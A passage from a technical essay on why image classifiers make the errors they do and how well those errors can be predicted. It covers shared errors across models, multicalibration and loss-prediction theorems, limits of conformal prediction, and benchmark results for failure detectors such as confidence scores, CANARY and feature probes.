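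Such cases are examples of underspecification, in which the data and the training method do not determine which of many equally accurate models an engineer will get. It arises because many rules fit the same examples, and chance decides which of them a particular run learns. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) treat it as a general problem for the field in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*.

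### Errors that many models share

Different classifiers often fail on the same images, which would be rare if chance decided every error. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 ImageNet classifiers in pairs and found that both were right or both were wrong on 85% of images on average, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) reports that, among the same 66 models, the less accurate of two is right where the better one is wrong on fewer than 9% of images, and for most pairs on fewer than 5%. Two training runs of the same design differ by about as much, according to figures from Bhojanapalli and colleagues.

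Accurate models agree on most images simply because both are usually right. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, correct for this with a measure called error consistency:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of images that both models get right or both get wrong, and c_exp is the share we would expect by chance. Two models with 90% accuracy would match on 82% of images by chance, so if they match on 91%, κ is 0.5. A κ of 0 means the models match no more often than chance, and 1 means they fail on exactly the same images. Mania and colleagues' averages correspond to a κ of about 0.6.

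Geirhos and colleagues compared the errors of 16 standard networks with one another and with those of people. The highest agreement beyond chance (κ) was 0.793, between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which differ greatly in design. That result comes from outline drawings of objects, so it may not hold for ordinary photographs. Between networks and people, κ was close to zero on the drawings and on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. An image that many networks misclassify may therefore be hard only for networks that learn in a similar way from similar data.

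Vasudevan and colleagues compared two strong models. The better one corrected 209 of the weaker one's errors, more than half, and made 170 new ones. The two models had about 170 errors in common, whereas independent models with the same error rates would have shared about six. These counts give a κ of about 0.46.

After the panel reviewed the better model's new answers, the model had 249 errors, between 78 and 106 of them on images the first model had got right. The two models were not repeated runs of the same training, so we cannot tell how much of the change in which images were misclassified was due to chance.

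Most of these measurements come from classifiers much weaker than today's best, but Guo's comparison suggests that newer models still misclassify many of the same images as older ones. Shared errors also limit how much adding a second classifier can improve safety.

### Telling the two sources apart

To tell whether an error comes from the image or from the training run, engineers can train the same design on the same data many times and record ε_i, the share of runs that misclassify labelled test image i. If ε_i is close to 1, the error comes from the image, given this design and training set, because it occurs in almost every run. If ε_i is 0.1, only one run in ten gets the image wrong, so the error depends on the run. Many images fall between these extremes, such as the one that 63.8% of Jordan's networks misclassified.

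We can use the same numbers to estimate how many errors will survive retraining. An image contributes ε_i to the average number of errors in one run and ε_i² to the average number that two runs share. Jordan's networks each made about 558 errors on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The predicted standard deviation of 0.145 points implies that a second run would repeat about 350 of them and replace the other 210 or so. The share replaced is close to the two-fifths that Bhojanapalli and colleagues' figures imply for a different network.

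An error that appears in every run still needs an explanation. The label may be wrong, as it was for most of the images whose labels none of Guo's classifiers predicted. If the label is right, engineers can change the model's design and see whether the error disappears. They can also add or remove similar training images, as Feldman and Zhang did, because a single training photograph sometimes determines whether most runs classify an image correctly.

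When an error depends on the training run, studying the image or the training data cannot show in advance whether a particular network will make it. The network's known errors do not help either, because errors on different images are nearly independent. After training, the network's answer to each image is fixed, but recognising a wrong answer still requires knowing the correct label. If several runs disagree on an unlabelled image that has only one correct label, at least one of them must be wrong. Comparing runs cannot reveal a mistake that all of them make.

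## Theoretical limits on predicting a classifier's errors

Engineers can train a separate program to predict which of a classifier's answers are wrong. But if the program recognises the errors well enough, the engineers can also use it to correct the classifier. This limits how predictable the errors of a well-trained classifier can be.

### Reversing the answers

Suppose a classifier has only two possible answers, "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian", and a program can recognise a group of images, R, on which the classifier is usually wrong. Engineers can then reverse every answer in R. If R makes up a share P(R) of all images and the classifier gets a share q of them wrong, the total error rate falls by

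P(R)q − P(R)(1 − q) = P(R)(2q − 1)

If R contains 2% of all images and the classifier gets 60% of those wrong, reversing its answers on R removes 0.4 percentage points of error. The error rate can't fall below zero, so a classifier that starts at 5% can be corrected by this amount at most 12 times. Once engineers have made all such corrections, no recognisable group remains on which the classifier is mostly wrong.

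The argument applies only to recognisable groups of images. With two classes, the misclassified images form a group on which the classifier is always wrong, and reversing its answers on that group would make it perfect. But a program that could pick out this group would have solved the original problem, because its output and the classifier's answer together give the correct label.

Engineers also need enough labelled images to confirm that the classifier gets most of a group wrong. In a test set of 10,000 images, a group that makes up 2% has about 200 images, and 120 errors among them would be strong evidence. If engineers search thousands of much smaller groups, some will look mostly misclassified by chance.

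In *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties*, Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth (2022) propose that companies pay outsiders to find groups on which a model does badly. Each outsider submits a program that recognises the group and a second model that does better on it. The company checks the improvement on held-out data and, if it is real, uses the second model for that group. The method also prevents later corrections from making the model much worse on groups corrected earlier. A model has the lowest possible error rate exactly when no such pair of a group and a better model exists.

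### Groups with many errors

A recognisable group of images can have a much higher error rate than average. Suppose a pedestrian classifier gets 1% of all images wrong but 10% of foggy ones, and 2% of images are foggy. A warning on every foggy image would catch a fifth of all errors, with nine false alarms for each error caught. Reversing the classifier's answers in fog, however, would raise its error rate there from 10% to 90%.

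When a classifier makes many errors on a group of images, a better model for that group may not exist. Globus-Harris and colleagues mention photographs of partly hidden faces, which may simply be hard to recognise. They therefore require outsiders to submit both a group with many errors and a model that does better on it.

With more than two classes, knowing that an answer is wrong does not reveal the right one. If an ImageNet classifier wrongly labels a photograph "Great Pyrenees", 999 other classes remain. Suppose it gives this label to a group of photographs and is right for 40% of them, while the other 60% are spread evenly over 20 other breeds. The label is wrong for most of the photographs, but each of the other breeds would be right for only 3%. Unless a program can tell these photographs apart, "Great Pyrenees" remains the best answer for all of them. A program that could judge any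 proposed label would be more useful than one that only detects the classifier's errors, because engineers could try the 1,000 labels in turn until it accepted one.

### Calibration within groups

A classifier may already give lower probabilities to its answers on foggy images. If so, engineers don't need another program to identify those answers as less reliable. The more closely the classifier's probabilities match how often its answers are correct within each group of images, the less another program can improve on them.

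A model's probabilities can be calibrated on average but not within groups. Suppose a model gives some images a 0.9 probability of showing a pedestrian, and 90% of them do. If half are daytime scenes that all show pedestrians, and half are night scenes of which 80% do, the model is underconfident by day and overconfident at night.

*Multicalibration*, introduced in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), requires a model's probabilities to be right within each of many possibly overlapping groups. The paper's main positive result is that for any collection of large groups, some model is calibrated on all of them to within a chosen tolerance and is only slightly more complex than a description of the groups.

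We can measure how far a model falls short. Let y be 1 if image x shows a pedestrian and 0 if it doesn't, and let p(x) be the model's probability that it does. The multicalibration error is

max over c of |E[(y − p(x)) c(x)]|

where E is the average over all images and c is a weight between −1 and 1 that a program can calculate from the image and the model's output. A weight of 1 on night scenes and 0 elsewhere picks out the night scenes. Among the images in the example, half are night scenes with a gap of 0.1 between stated and observed frequencies, so this weight gives an error of 0.05.

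### When another program can predict the loss better

*When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) connects multicalibration to the prediction of errors. It mainly studies two-class models that give probabilities, and measures their error with a loss such as (y − p)². If a model gives a probability p of 0.9 that an image shows a pedestrian, the loss is 0.01 when it does and 0.81 when it doesn't. If that probability is right, the average loss is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. The general formula for this average, p(1 − p), serves as the model's own estimate of its loss.

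An outside program receives the image and the value of p, and learns to predict the loss. Its advantage is the amount by which its mean squared error is lower than that of the model's own estimate. Let A be the largest advantage of any program in a chosen family, A′ the largest in a slightly bigger family, and M the model's multicalibration error for a matching set of weights. Gollakota and colleagues proved that

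A/2 ≤ M ≤ √A′

An outside program can therefore improve on the model's own estimate only if the model is miscalibrated on some group that programs of this kind can recognise. Conversely, any such miscalibration makes an improvement possible. The proof for squared loss is short:

1. Since y is 0 or 1, y² equals y, and the actual loss minus the model's own estimate is (y − p)² − p(1 − p) = (y − p)(1 − 2p).
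2. Let δ be the outside program's estimate minus the model's own. Switching to the outside estimate lowers the mean squared error by 2E[δ(1 − 2p)(y − p)] − E[δ²].
3. If this advantage is A, then E[δ(1 − 2p)(y − p)] is at least A/2, because E[δ²] can't be negative. This is a multicalibration error with the weight c = δ(1 − 2p).
4. In the other direction, suppose some δ between −1 and 1 makes that average equal to a positive number β. Adding βδ to the model's own estimate lowers the mean squared error by at least 2β² − β² = β².

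The weights contain the factor 1 − 2p, which is zero when the predicted probability p is 0.5. The squared loss is then 0.25 whatever the label is, so a model that gives 0.5 to every image estimates its own loss perfectly, even if every image shows a pedestrian. Miscalibration at this value therefore does not help an outside program predict the loss.

Errors can still be predictable under the theorem. Suppose the pedestrian classifier is right on 90% of foggy images and assigns its answers on them a probability of 0.9. Recognising fog would not help an outside program predict these errors better, because the classifier's own probabilities already show that these images are riskier. If the classifier assigns 0.99 instead, its own estimate of the squared loss is about 0.01, while the true average is about 0.10, so a program that recognises fog can estimate the loss more accurately. Engineers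 could then lower the probabilities to 0.9, which would improve the warnings without changing any answers, because 0.9 is still above one half.

Gollakota and colleagues extended the result to classifiers that give only answers, provided that no blanket substitution, such as replacing every "cat" with "dog", would make them more accurate. The baseline is then the average error rate for each answer. This is much easier to beat, and an error predictor could do so just by recognising fog.

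Researchers tested the theory on two tabular datasets, one about credit defaults and the other about bank marketing. They trained six types of model and measured calibration in 13 groups of people in one dataset and 15 in the other, defined by features such as occupation, education and gender. They then used four types of outside program to predict each model's squared loss. The programs had a larger advantage on models with a higher multicalibration error. The advantage was negligible, even within groups, for the models that were well calibrated overall: logistic regression, random forests and small neural networks.

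These experiments did not include images, but *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (Hansen, Devic and colleagues, 2024) tested image models along with tabular and language models. It found that models with good ordinary calibration tend to be relatively well calibrated within groups too. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) cites evidence that ordinary calibration methods sometimes improve calibration within groups more than setting data aside for a dedicated correction. An outside program with the same information as a well-calibrated image classifier may therefore have little to add, though these tests covered only a few of the groups that a program could recognise.

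The theorem also applies to networks with a second output that learns to predict the loss of the first. If the second output predicts this loss much better than the first output's own estimate does, the first has not made full use of the information available to the network. The second output may still be useful during training, because it can show where the first needs to improve.

### Lists of possible labels

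Instead of predicting which single answers are wrong, engineers can have a classifier return a list of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability. The usual method is conformal prediction. Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, use a common version of it, which needs some labelled images that the classifier did not train on. With 999 such images and a target of 90%, it works as follows:

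1. For each labelled image, calculate a score of 1 minus the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the 900th as the threshold.
3. For a new image, calculate the score of every possible label in the same way, and list those whose score is no higher than the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.8, the list contains every label with a probability of at least 0.2. For a picture with probabilities of 0.67 for cat, 0.24 for chicken and 0.09 for dog, the list is "cat, chicken".

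If the new image comes from the same source as the others, the score of its correct label is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900. This holds for any classifier and any distribution of images, but a poor classifier produces longer lists.

The probability that the list contains the right label is called its coverage, and the method guarantees coverage only on average. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) gives the example of a method that is wrong for 10% of men and 0% of women. With equal numbers of men and women, its average error rate meets a 5% limit, but that figure is misleading for both groups.

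Ding and colleagues found much larger differences in Pl@ntNet-300K, a collection of photographs of 1,081 plant species. The lists were meant to include the right species 90% of the time and contained 1.57 species on average, but for 421 species they included the right one less than half the time. Common species count for more in the overall success rate, so good results on them can hide poor results on rare ones. Most species have fewer than ten test photographs, so the figures for individual species are rough.

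Setting a separate threshold for each species raised every species to at least 50%, but the average list then contained 780 species. With a 90% target, a species with fewer than nine labelled photographs has no usable threshold and has to go on every list. A compromise that adjusts the scores for how common each species is gave lists of 2.57 species on average but left 180 species below 50%.

### Why no method can guarantee coverage for each image

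Even a guarantee for each species holds only on average over all photographs of that species. A guarantee for each image would require the list for any given photograph to contain the right label with, say, 90% probability. Vovk, adapting a result by Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, proved that no method can give a useful guarantee of this kind without assumptions about the distribution.

The theorem assumes that the method has a finite number of independent labelled examples and that its guarantee holds for every possible distribution. Under these assumptions, for almost every image that has zero probability of appearing exactly, the list must include each possible label with a probability of at least 90%. With 1,000 classes, the list must therefore contain at least 900 labels on average.

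Nearly the same reasoning applies to digital images, even though the number of possible pixel grids is finite and some images can recur. Suppose a photograph of a dog makes up one in a trillion of all images, and a method uses a million labelled examples. Suppose also that a second distribution differs only in that the correct label for this photograph is "teapot". The photograph has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being among the examples, so the method almost always gets the same examples in both cases and produces the same list. Since the guarantee must also hold for the second distribution, the list must include "teapot" with a probability of almost 90% or more. The same argument works for every other label.

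People would dismiss the teapot because they assume that similar images usually have similar labels. If statisticians make assumptions of this kind, some methods approach the right coverage for each input as the number of examples grows. But that guarantee depends on the assumptions, which nobody can check around every image.

In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019), Barber, Candès and colleagues asked whether a weaker guarantee could hold for every group above a certain size. Suppose we want 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of the population. A crude solution is to aim for 99.5% coverage overall. Even if all the misses fall in one such group, they amount to at most 5% of it. But this makes the predictions much vaguer. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do essentially better than this crude approach when predicting numbers,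 such as a change in blood pressure.

Useful guarantees are possible for a limited collection of groups chosen in advance, such as patients sorted by age and sex, if the collection is simple enough for the number of examples. One natural collection contains every group of inputs within some distance of a central point. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. For images of that size and this collection of groups, one of Barber and colleagues' results implies that about 75,000 labelled examples or fewer would be too few to improve on the crude approach. That result also concerns predicting numbers, and it requires the guarantee to hold under slightly weaker conditions than independent sampling.

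A guarantee on average coverage also limits how low coverage can be for most inputs. If average coverage is 95%, at least 90% of images must have coverage of at least 50%, because otherwise the misses would add up to more than 5%. Colombo (2026), in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, proved this and showed that the bound improves if coverage varies little between inputs. On CIFAR-10, Colombo estimated the variance of coverage between inputs at about 0.007. If we ignore the uncertainty of the estimate, at least 90% of images must then have coverage of at least about 70%.

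However, Colombo estimated each image's coverage from a handful of similar images, so the result applies to groups of similar images rather than individual ones. Once the classifier and threshold are fixed, the list of predicted labels for an image with one correct label either contains that label or doesn't. Coverage is then 1 for 95% of images and 0 for the other 5%, which gives a variance of 0.0475, the largest possible when average coverage is 95%.

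A program can sometimes find where coverage is low. Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues proved a result much like that of Gollakota and colleagues in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025). Coverage differs from the target on some inputs exactly when a program can predict the misses better than by giving every input the target probability.

A weak program may fail to find a pattern that exists. Braun and colleagues showed this with artificial data in which only one of eight features affected the coverage of the prediction sets. The true average difference from the 90% target was 9.8 percentage points. With 1,500 test points, a common method that divides the inputs into clusters estimated the difference at 1.6 points, hardly more than its estimate of 1.4 for prediction sets with the right coverage everywhere. A trained classifier estimated it at 9.1 points. A classifier's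 errors may therefore be predictable by other means even if a search finds no pattern in them.

### What it would take to foresee an error

People can call an error unpredictable because the image lacks the information needed to predict it, because a program cannot extract that information, or because the program lacks other data that would help.

If an image lacks the information needed to identify what it shows, no observer can predict from the image alone whether a classifier will mislabel it. Suppose a set of photographs of striped faces look the same, but 60% show body paint and 40% show sunscreen. "Body paint" is the best answer, but it will be wrong 40% of the time, and nobody can tell from a photograph whether it is one of the 40%. The best any model can do is assign body paint a probability of 0.6. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) call this uncertainty Bayes noise in *What Does It Take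 to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* and count it among the reasons why models that can decline to answer still make mistakes.

Bayes noise cannot explain most failures on images within the classifier's specification, because informed people agree on the correct labels. These images contain the information needed to label them correctly, but the classifier failed to use it.

Some of these errors can be predicted with more computation or a better choice of calculation. In the task with two concentric spheres, a program that adds up the squares of a point's 500 coordinates can identify every error that a trained network makes, without any further examples. The program also solves the task by itself, so the network would be unnecessary. Nobody knows such a simple formula for photographs. Gollakota and colleagues point out that a small outside program may do better if it can use the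 classifier's internal calculations, because these can contain signals that the program could not compute from the pixels. A sufficiently powerful program could recompute those signals from the image.

Other errors can be predicted only with additional data. More training photographs may be enough, but sometimes the missing information is about the particular image. ImageNet's relabellers needed to know who had taken a photograph of a snake to identify the species. Gollakota and colleagues describe a hospital that uses an X-ray model trained elsewhere. Its doctors also have their own observations and the patient's medical history, so even if the model makes full use of the X-ray, they may foresee errors that no analysis of the image would reveal.

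It is often hard to tell which of these explanations applies. Globus-Harris and colleagues suggest that if a model's error rate on some group is still high after many people have tried to lower it, engineers probably need better data on that group. The failed attempts are reasonable evidence of this but not proof, because a more powerful program might succeed with the existing data. If the images are ambiguous, more photographs of the same kind will not help.

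## How well failure detectors work

A failure detector scores how likely each of a classifier's answers is to be right. In theory, it adds little if the classifier's probabilities are well calibrated within every recognisable group of images. Test results on real classifiers are mostly consistent with this. The highest class probability is a useful warning signal, and more elaborate scores rarely improve on it by much.

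### Declining to answer

In selective classification, a system gives the classifier's answer if such a score reaches a threshold, and otherwise declines to answer and passes the image to a person. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) traces the best rule to work by Chow in 1970, which sets the threshold by how bad declining is compared with a wrong answer. If a wrong answer is 20 times as bad as asking a person, for example, the system should answer only when the chance of an error is below 1 in 20. The threshold is then 95%, provided the score is a true probability.

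Coverage is the share of images that the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. A lower threshold raises coverage and usually raises risk too. The risk–coverage curve shows this trade-off. In 2017, Geifman and El-Yaniv reduced the risk on ImageNet to 2% at 60% coverage, counting an answer as right if the correct label was among the five best guesses.

Suppose a classifier labels five images and, from most to least confident, its answers are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. Its risk is 0 if it answers only the one or two images it is most confident about, 1/3 if it answers three, 1/4 if it answers four and 2/5 if it answers all five. The average of these five risks, about 0.20, is the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), and lower is better. If the two wrong answers had been the least confident, the AURC would have been 0.13.

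Another common measure, the AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen error has a lower score than a randomly chosen correct answer, with ties counting as half. The example has two errors and three correct answers, which make six pairs. Five are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.83. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and a value of 0.5 means the score carries no information about correctness (*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, 2026).

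### False alarms when errors are rare

A detector with a good AUROC can still raise far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose a classifier makes 100 errors on 10,000 images, and a detector flags 80% of the errors and 10% of the correct answers. It flags 80 errors and 990 correct answers, so only 7.5% of its warnings are right. The other 20 errors are among the 8,930 images it doesn't flag.

Checking every flagged image may still be worthwhile. If people correct the mistakes they find, the error rate falls from 1% to 0.2%, though they have to check about 13 images for each error.

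The number of false alarms per error caught depends heavily on how accurate the classifier is. If the classifier makes only 10 errors in 10,000, the same detector catches 8 of them and raises 999 false alarms, or about 125 for each error caught. If the classifier makes 700 errors, there are fewer than two false alarms for each one caught. The AUROC is 0.85 in both cases because it doesn't depend on how common errors are. Researchers often test detectors on classifiers that make many errors, so a detector with a good published AUROC can still raise a great many false alarms on a classifier that is right 99.9% of the time.

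### What the scores measure

The simplest score is the highest class probability, which the classifier already calculates. Similar measures, such as the margin between the two highest class scores and the entropy, use the same output. Entropy measures how widely the classifier spreads its probability over the classes.

Other scores measure whether the network's answer stays the same when the image changes slightly. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, applied six mild changes, such as a two-degree rotation or slight blur, and counted how often the answer stayed the same. Over 48 runs with pretrained networks, this count had an average AUROC of 0.700, compared with 0.876 for the highest class probability. Among answers with a probability of at least 0.9, its AUROC was 0.508, so it was almost useless for finding confident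 errors.

The reason is that stability mostly repeats what the margin already shows. If the two highest class scores are 5 and 2, a change to the image can alter the answer only if it closes a gap of 3. In general, with γ for the margin and Δ for the list of changes in the class scores, an answer can flip only if

γ ≤ √2 × ‖Δ‖

where ‖Δ‖ is the length of Δ. Stability can therefore add information only if wrong answers tend to move further than right ones with the same margin. Kalita and Singh checked this, and the size of the movement predicted errors with an AUROC of just 0.515. Stability did help with some noisy images and with adversarial attacks, where the classifier's confidence is itself misleading.

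An ensemble consists of several networks that classify the same image, and disagreement among them suggests that the classification may be wrong. Engineers can also average the networks' probabilities and use the highest average as the score. Kalita and Singh found that this barely helped when five networks differed only in their last layer, raising the AUROC from 0.851 to 0.854. Networks trained separately from start to finish differ more and do better, as described below, but five of them need about five times as much computation as one.

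A network's features are the numbers in the layer just before the class scores. Distance scores measure how far an image's features are from those of training images, on the theory that the classifier is less reliable on unfamiliar inputs. Engineers can also train a separate program to predict errors from the features, using labelled images on which they know whether the classifier was right.

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) compared many of these methods on six image collections. No method consistently beat the highest class probability across the realistic kinds of failure it tested. On ordinary test images from CIFAR-100, for example, a vision transformer (a common type of network) had an AURC of 1.4% with the highest class probability and 2.1% with a distance score. The distance score did best on images of things entirely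 unlike the training classes, which are outside the classifier's specification.

The comparison also showed that AUROC alone can be misleading. ConfidNet, a trained error predictor, had a higher AUROC on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than dropout sampling, which runs the network many times with random parts switched off and averages the probabilities. But dropout sampling also made the classifier more accurate, so fewer errors got through overall. On CIFAR-100, its AURC was 6.7%, compared with 7.3% for ConfidNet.

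Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding distorts the simplest score, the highest class probability. Computers round very high probabilities to exactly 1, which creates ties between answers that would otherwise get different scores. On CIFAR-10, storing the numbers with 64 bits instead of the usual 32 raised the vision transformer's AUROC from 0.86 to 0.95. Some methods may therefore have looked better than the highest class probability only because of rounding.

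### What confidence leaves out

Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, asked what a distance score could add to the highest class probability. Their main network, ViT-B/16, describes each image with 768 features, and the highest class probability reduces these to one number. Let s be that probability, φ the image's features and δ a small change to them. Then

s(φ + δ) ≈ s(φ) + ∇s · δ

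where ∇s points in the direction in which the probability rises fastest. Any small change at right angles to ∇s has almost no effect on the probability, and 767 of the 768 dimensions are at right angles to it. Two images can therefore have quite different features and the same confidence score.

This leaves room for a better detector but doesn't guarantee one, because the directions that don't affect confidence may contain no information about errors. The direction of ∇s also differs from image to image, so no fixed set of 767 directions leaves confidence unchanged for every image.

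Shin and Kim tested many distance scores to see which ones add new information. Among scores used alone, measuring the distance to training images of the predicted class, instead of to all training images, improved the AUROC by 5.6 percentage points. Combining the scores with the highest class probability shrank this advantage to about 0.2 points. Training already separates the classes well in the features, and the class probabilities reflect this separation, so a distance that measures it mostly repeats the same information.

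The researchers built their own detector, CANARY, to use what remains:

1. Take the training images that the network classifies correctly and find the 512 directions in which their features vary most. Remove these directions, which leaves 256 for ViT-B/16.
2. For a new image, measure the distance in the remaining directions to the 100th-nearest training image of the predicted class.
3. Convert the distance and the highest class probability into percentiles, by comparing them with those of correctly classified validation images.
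4. Combine the two percentiles as w ln(s_m) + (1 − w) ln(s_r), where s_m comes from the probability and s_r from the distance. Choose the weight w using ordinary validation images.

The chosen weight on confidence was 0.95 for ViT-B/16 and 0.70 for EfficientNet-B4, whose confidence separates errors from correct predictions less well. Shin and Kim then compared 20 detectors on 77 test sets. Seventy-five contain ImageNet photographs with artificial damage such as blur or noise. One of the other two is ImageNet-A, Hendrycks and colleagues' collection of misclassified photographs, and the other contains drawings and other renditions. The table gives the average AUROC for three networks.

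| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.8537 | 0.8531 | 0.8318 |
| TrustScore (distance to the predicted class compared with other classes) | 0.8262 | 0.8357 | 0.8073 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.4231 | 0.8070 | 0.7756 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.4939 | 0.5251 | 0.6837 |
| CANARY | 0.8545 | 0.8576 | 0.8406 |

Measured by AURC adjusted for accuracy, CANARY matched or beat confidence (the highest class probability) in 382 of 385 comparisons across five networks. The gain was less than one percentage point of AUROC for every network in the table, and it was smallest where confidence already worked best. Two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in their final training show the same pattern. For one version, confidence had an AUROC of 0.878 on ordinary ImageNet images, and CANARY improved average AUROC on the 77 test sets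 by 0.08 percentage points. For the other, confidence had an AUROC of 0.865, and the improvement was 0.42 points.

Most of the test sets contain damaged images or drawings, so the averages are only indirect evidence about ordinary photographs. ImageNet-A provides more direct evidence because its photographs are unaltered and show things the classifier has labels for. On ImageNet-A, the highest class probability had an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.70, depending on the network, and CANARY added between 0.2 and 1.6 points. The low AUROCs partly reflect how Hendrycks and colleagues chose the photographs.

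For the nine networks that Shin and Kim examined, the highest class probability had an AUROC between 0.85 and 0.88 on ImageNet's ordinary validation images. The true values are probably somewhat higher, because some of these images have wrong labels and a confident correct answer can be counted as a confident error.

CANARY can also miss errors on ordinary images. If a photograph's features are typical of the wrong class, the distance is small and the classifier may be confident too, in which case neither part of the score indicates an error.

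### When an extra signal makes detection worse

Adding a weak signal to a good one can make a failure detector worse. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and tested it on 10,000 ordinary images, of which it misclassified 708. Confidence, meaning the highest class probability, had an AUROC of 0.923, while the distance from an image's features to the average for the predicted class had an AUROC of 0.822. A logistic regression that combined confidence, entropy and distance scored 0.881, lower than confidence alone.

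The table gives the number of errors among the images that the system answers.

| Images answered | Highest class probability | Distance | All three signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 8 | 48 | 34 |
| 7,000 | 43 | 157 | 111 |
| 8,000 | 98 | 269 | 171 |
| 9,000 | 283 | 461 | 286 |
| 10,000 | 708 | 708 | 708 |

The combination did the most harm among the most trusted images, where it let through 34 errors instead of 8. Gogulapati suggests that the classifier gives most of these images nearly the same high probability. The small differences help to rank them, but variations in distance can easily outweigh those differences. The regression is also fitted to give accurate error probabilities, which is different from ranking the images correctly. By one measure, its probabilities were slightly better calibrated than those of a version without distance.

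This result comes from one training run with a very simple distance score, and the regression's training data contained only 76 errors. Shin and Kim's results show that a combination can avoid such damage, at least if engineers remove the redundant part of the distance and use validation images to set its weight.

Because the test images were ordinary, the experiment is also a fair example of how well confidence scores can detect errors. If the system declines to classify the 1,000 images with the lowest confidence scores, it avoids 60% of the errors. The 8 errors among the 5,000 images with the highest scores are much harder to avoid, because a threshold that excluded them all would leave more than half of the images unclassified.

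### The gap between real and ideal abstention

An ideal system would answer every image that the classifier gets right before any that it gets wrong. If the classifier's accuracy is a, such a system makes no errors until its coverage c exceeds a, after which its accuracy is a/c. Rabanser and Papernot call the difference between this ideal and a real system's accuracy the selective classification gap. Gogulapati's classifier classifies 92.9% of images correctly, so an ideal system could answer 90% of them without an error. The real system made 283 errors in 9,000 answers, a gap of 3.1 percentage points.

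Rabanser and Papernot proved that the gap is at most the sum of five terms:

- **Bayes noise:** some of the answered images are ambiguous.
- **Approximation error:** the model is too limited to give the best possible answer.
- **Ranking error:** the score leads the system to answer some images that are less likely to be right than others it declines.
- **Statistical noise:** the test set is finite, so measurements vary by chance. This term shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n test images.
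- **Practical problems:** training stops short of the best solution, or the images in use differ from those in training.

The terms overlap, so engineers can't measure each one and add them up. When an ordinary image has one clear label, each answer is either right or wrong, so by definition the ranking error equals the whole gap, apart from chance variation in the measurement. A larger network or more training can still help, but only by preventing errors or improving the ranking.

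This explains why better calibration may not improve a detector. If engineers lower every probability above 0.9 without changing the order of the images, the system still answers the same images at any given coverage. The most common correction, temperature scaling, divides all the class scores by one number before the softmax. It can change the order slightly, because the highest probability depends on all the class scores. In Rabanser and Papernot's experiments, it made the probabilities more accurate but left the gap almost unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap the most.

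They also trained a small network to predict errors from a ResNet-18's 512 features. On CIFAR-10, it did almost no better than the classifier's own confidence. On CIFAR-100 and a set of photographs of car models, it predicted the errors of ordinary networks substantially better than their confidence did, but did not improve on the ensemble. This fits the theorem by Gollakota and colleagues that another program can do better only where the classifier's own probabilities fall short. The experiment measured the squared error of the predictions, so part of the improvement could come from better calibration rather than better ranking.

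### Errors visible in a 3D model's features

A model's features can contain much clearer signs of failure than its confidence does. In *Does VGGT Know What It Does Not Know?*, Srinivasan and Nordström (2026) studied VGGT, a model that uses photographs of a scene to estimate its shape and where each camera was. They tested it on 903 deliberately difficult pairs of photographs, such as a gate seen from the air and from the ground. VGGT failed on 35% of the pairs, meaning that its estimated cameras misplaced hand-marked points by more than about 5% of the image width.

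The researchers then trained a probe, a logistic regression on VGGT's internal features, to predict these failures. On scene categories absent from its training data, the probe had an AUROC of 0.935, compared with 0.797 for the best of VGGT's own confidence scores and 0.777 for a classifier trained on all of VGGT's outputs. On the half of the pairs where VGGT was most confident, the AUROC was 0.900 for the probe and 0.699 for confidence. In that half, 12% of pairs still failed, compared with 3.8% in the half that the probe rated least likely to fail.

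The signal appeared partway through the network, in the layers that combine the two photographs. Probes on earlier layers, which process each photograph separately, never exceeded 0.652. A second model, π³, gave similar results.

This is strong evidence that a model's features can reveal confident errors, but image classifiers probably offer less room for improvement. VGGT reports confidence in the depth or position of each point in the scene, but none in its camera positions. A classifier's probabilities, however, are trained on the same labels used to judge its answers. The probe also learned from about 315 labelled failures, on pairs chosen to be difficult. An accurate classifier makes few errors, so engineers would have to label a very large number of ordinary images to collect as many.

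The probe also worked only for some kinds of failure. Without further training, it predicted errors in camera rotation on tourist photographs with an AUROC of 0.975, although there were only 22 such failures. On indoor scenes, most failures were errors in the direction the camera had moved, and the probe's AUROC was below 0.5. A new probe trained on indoor scenes reached about 0.91, so the features contained the signal, but the original probe had not learned to use it. A probe for an image classifier could likewise miss kinds of error that were absent from its training examples.

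### Errors that recur on the same screens

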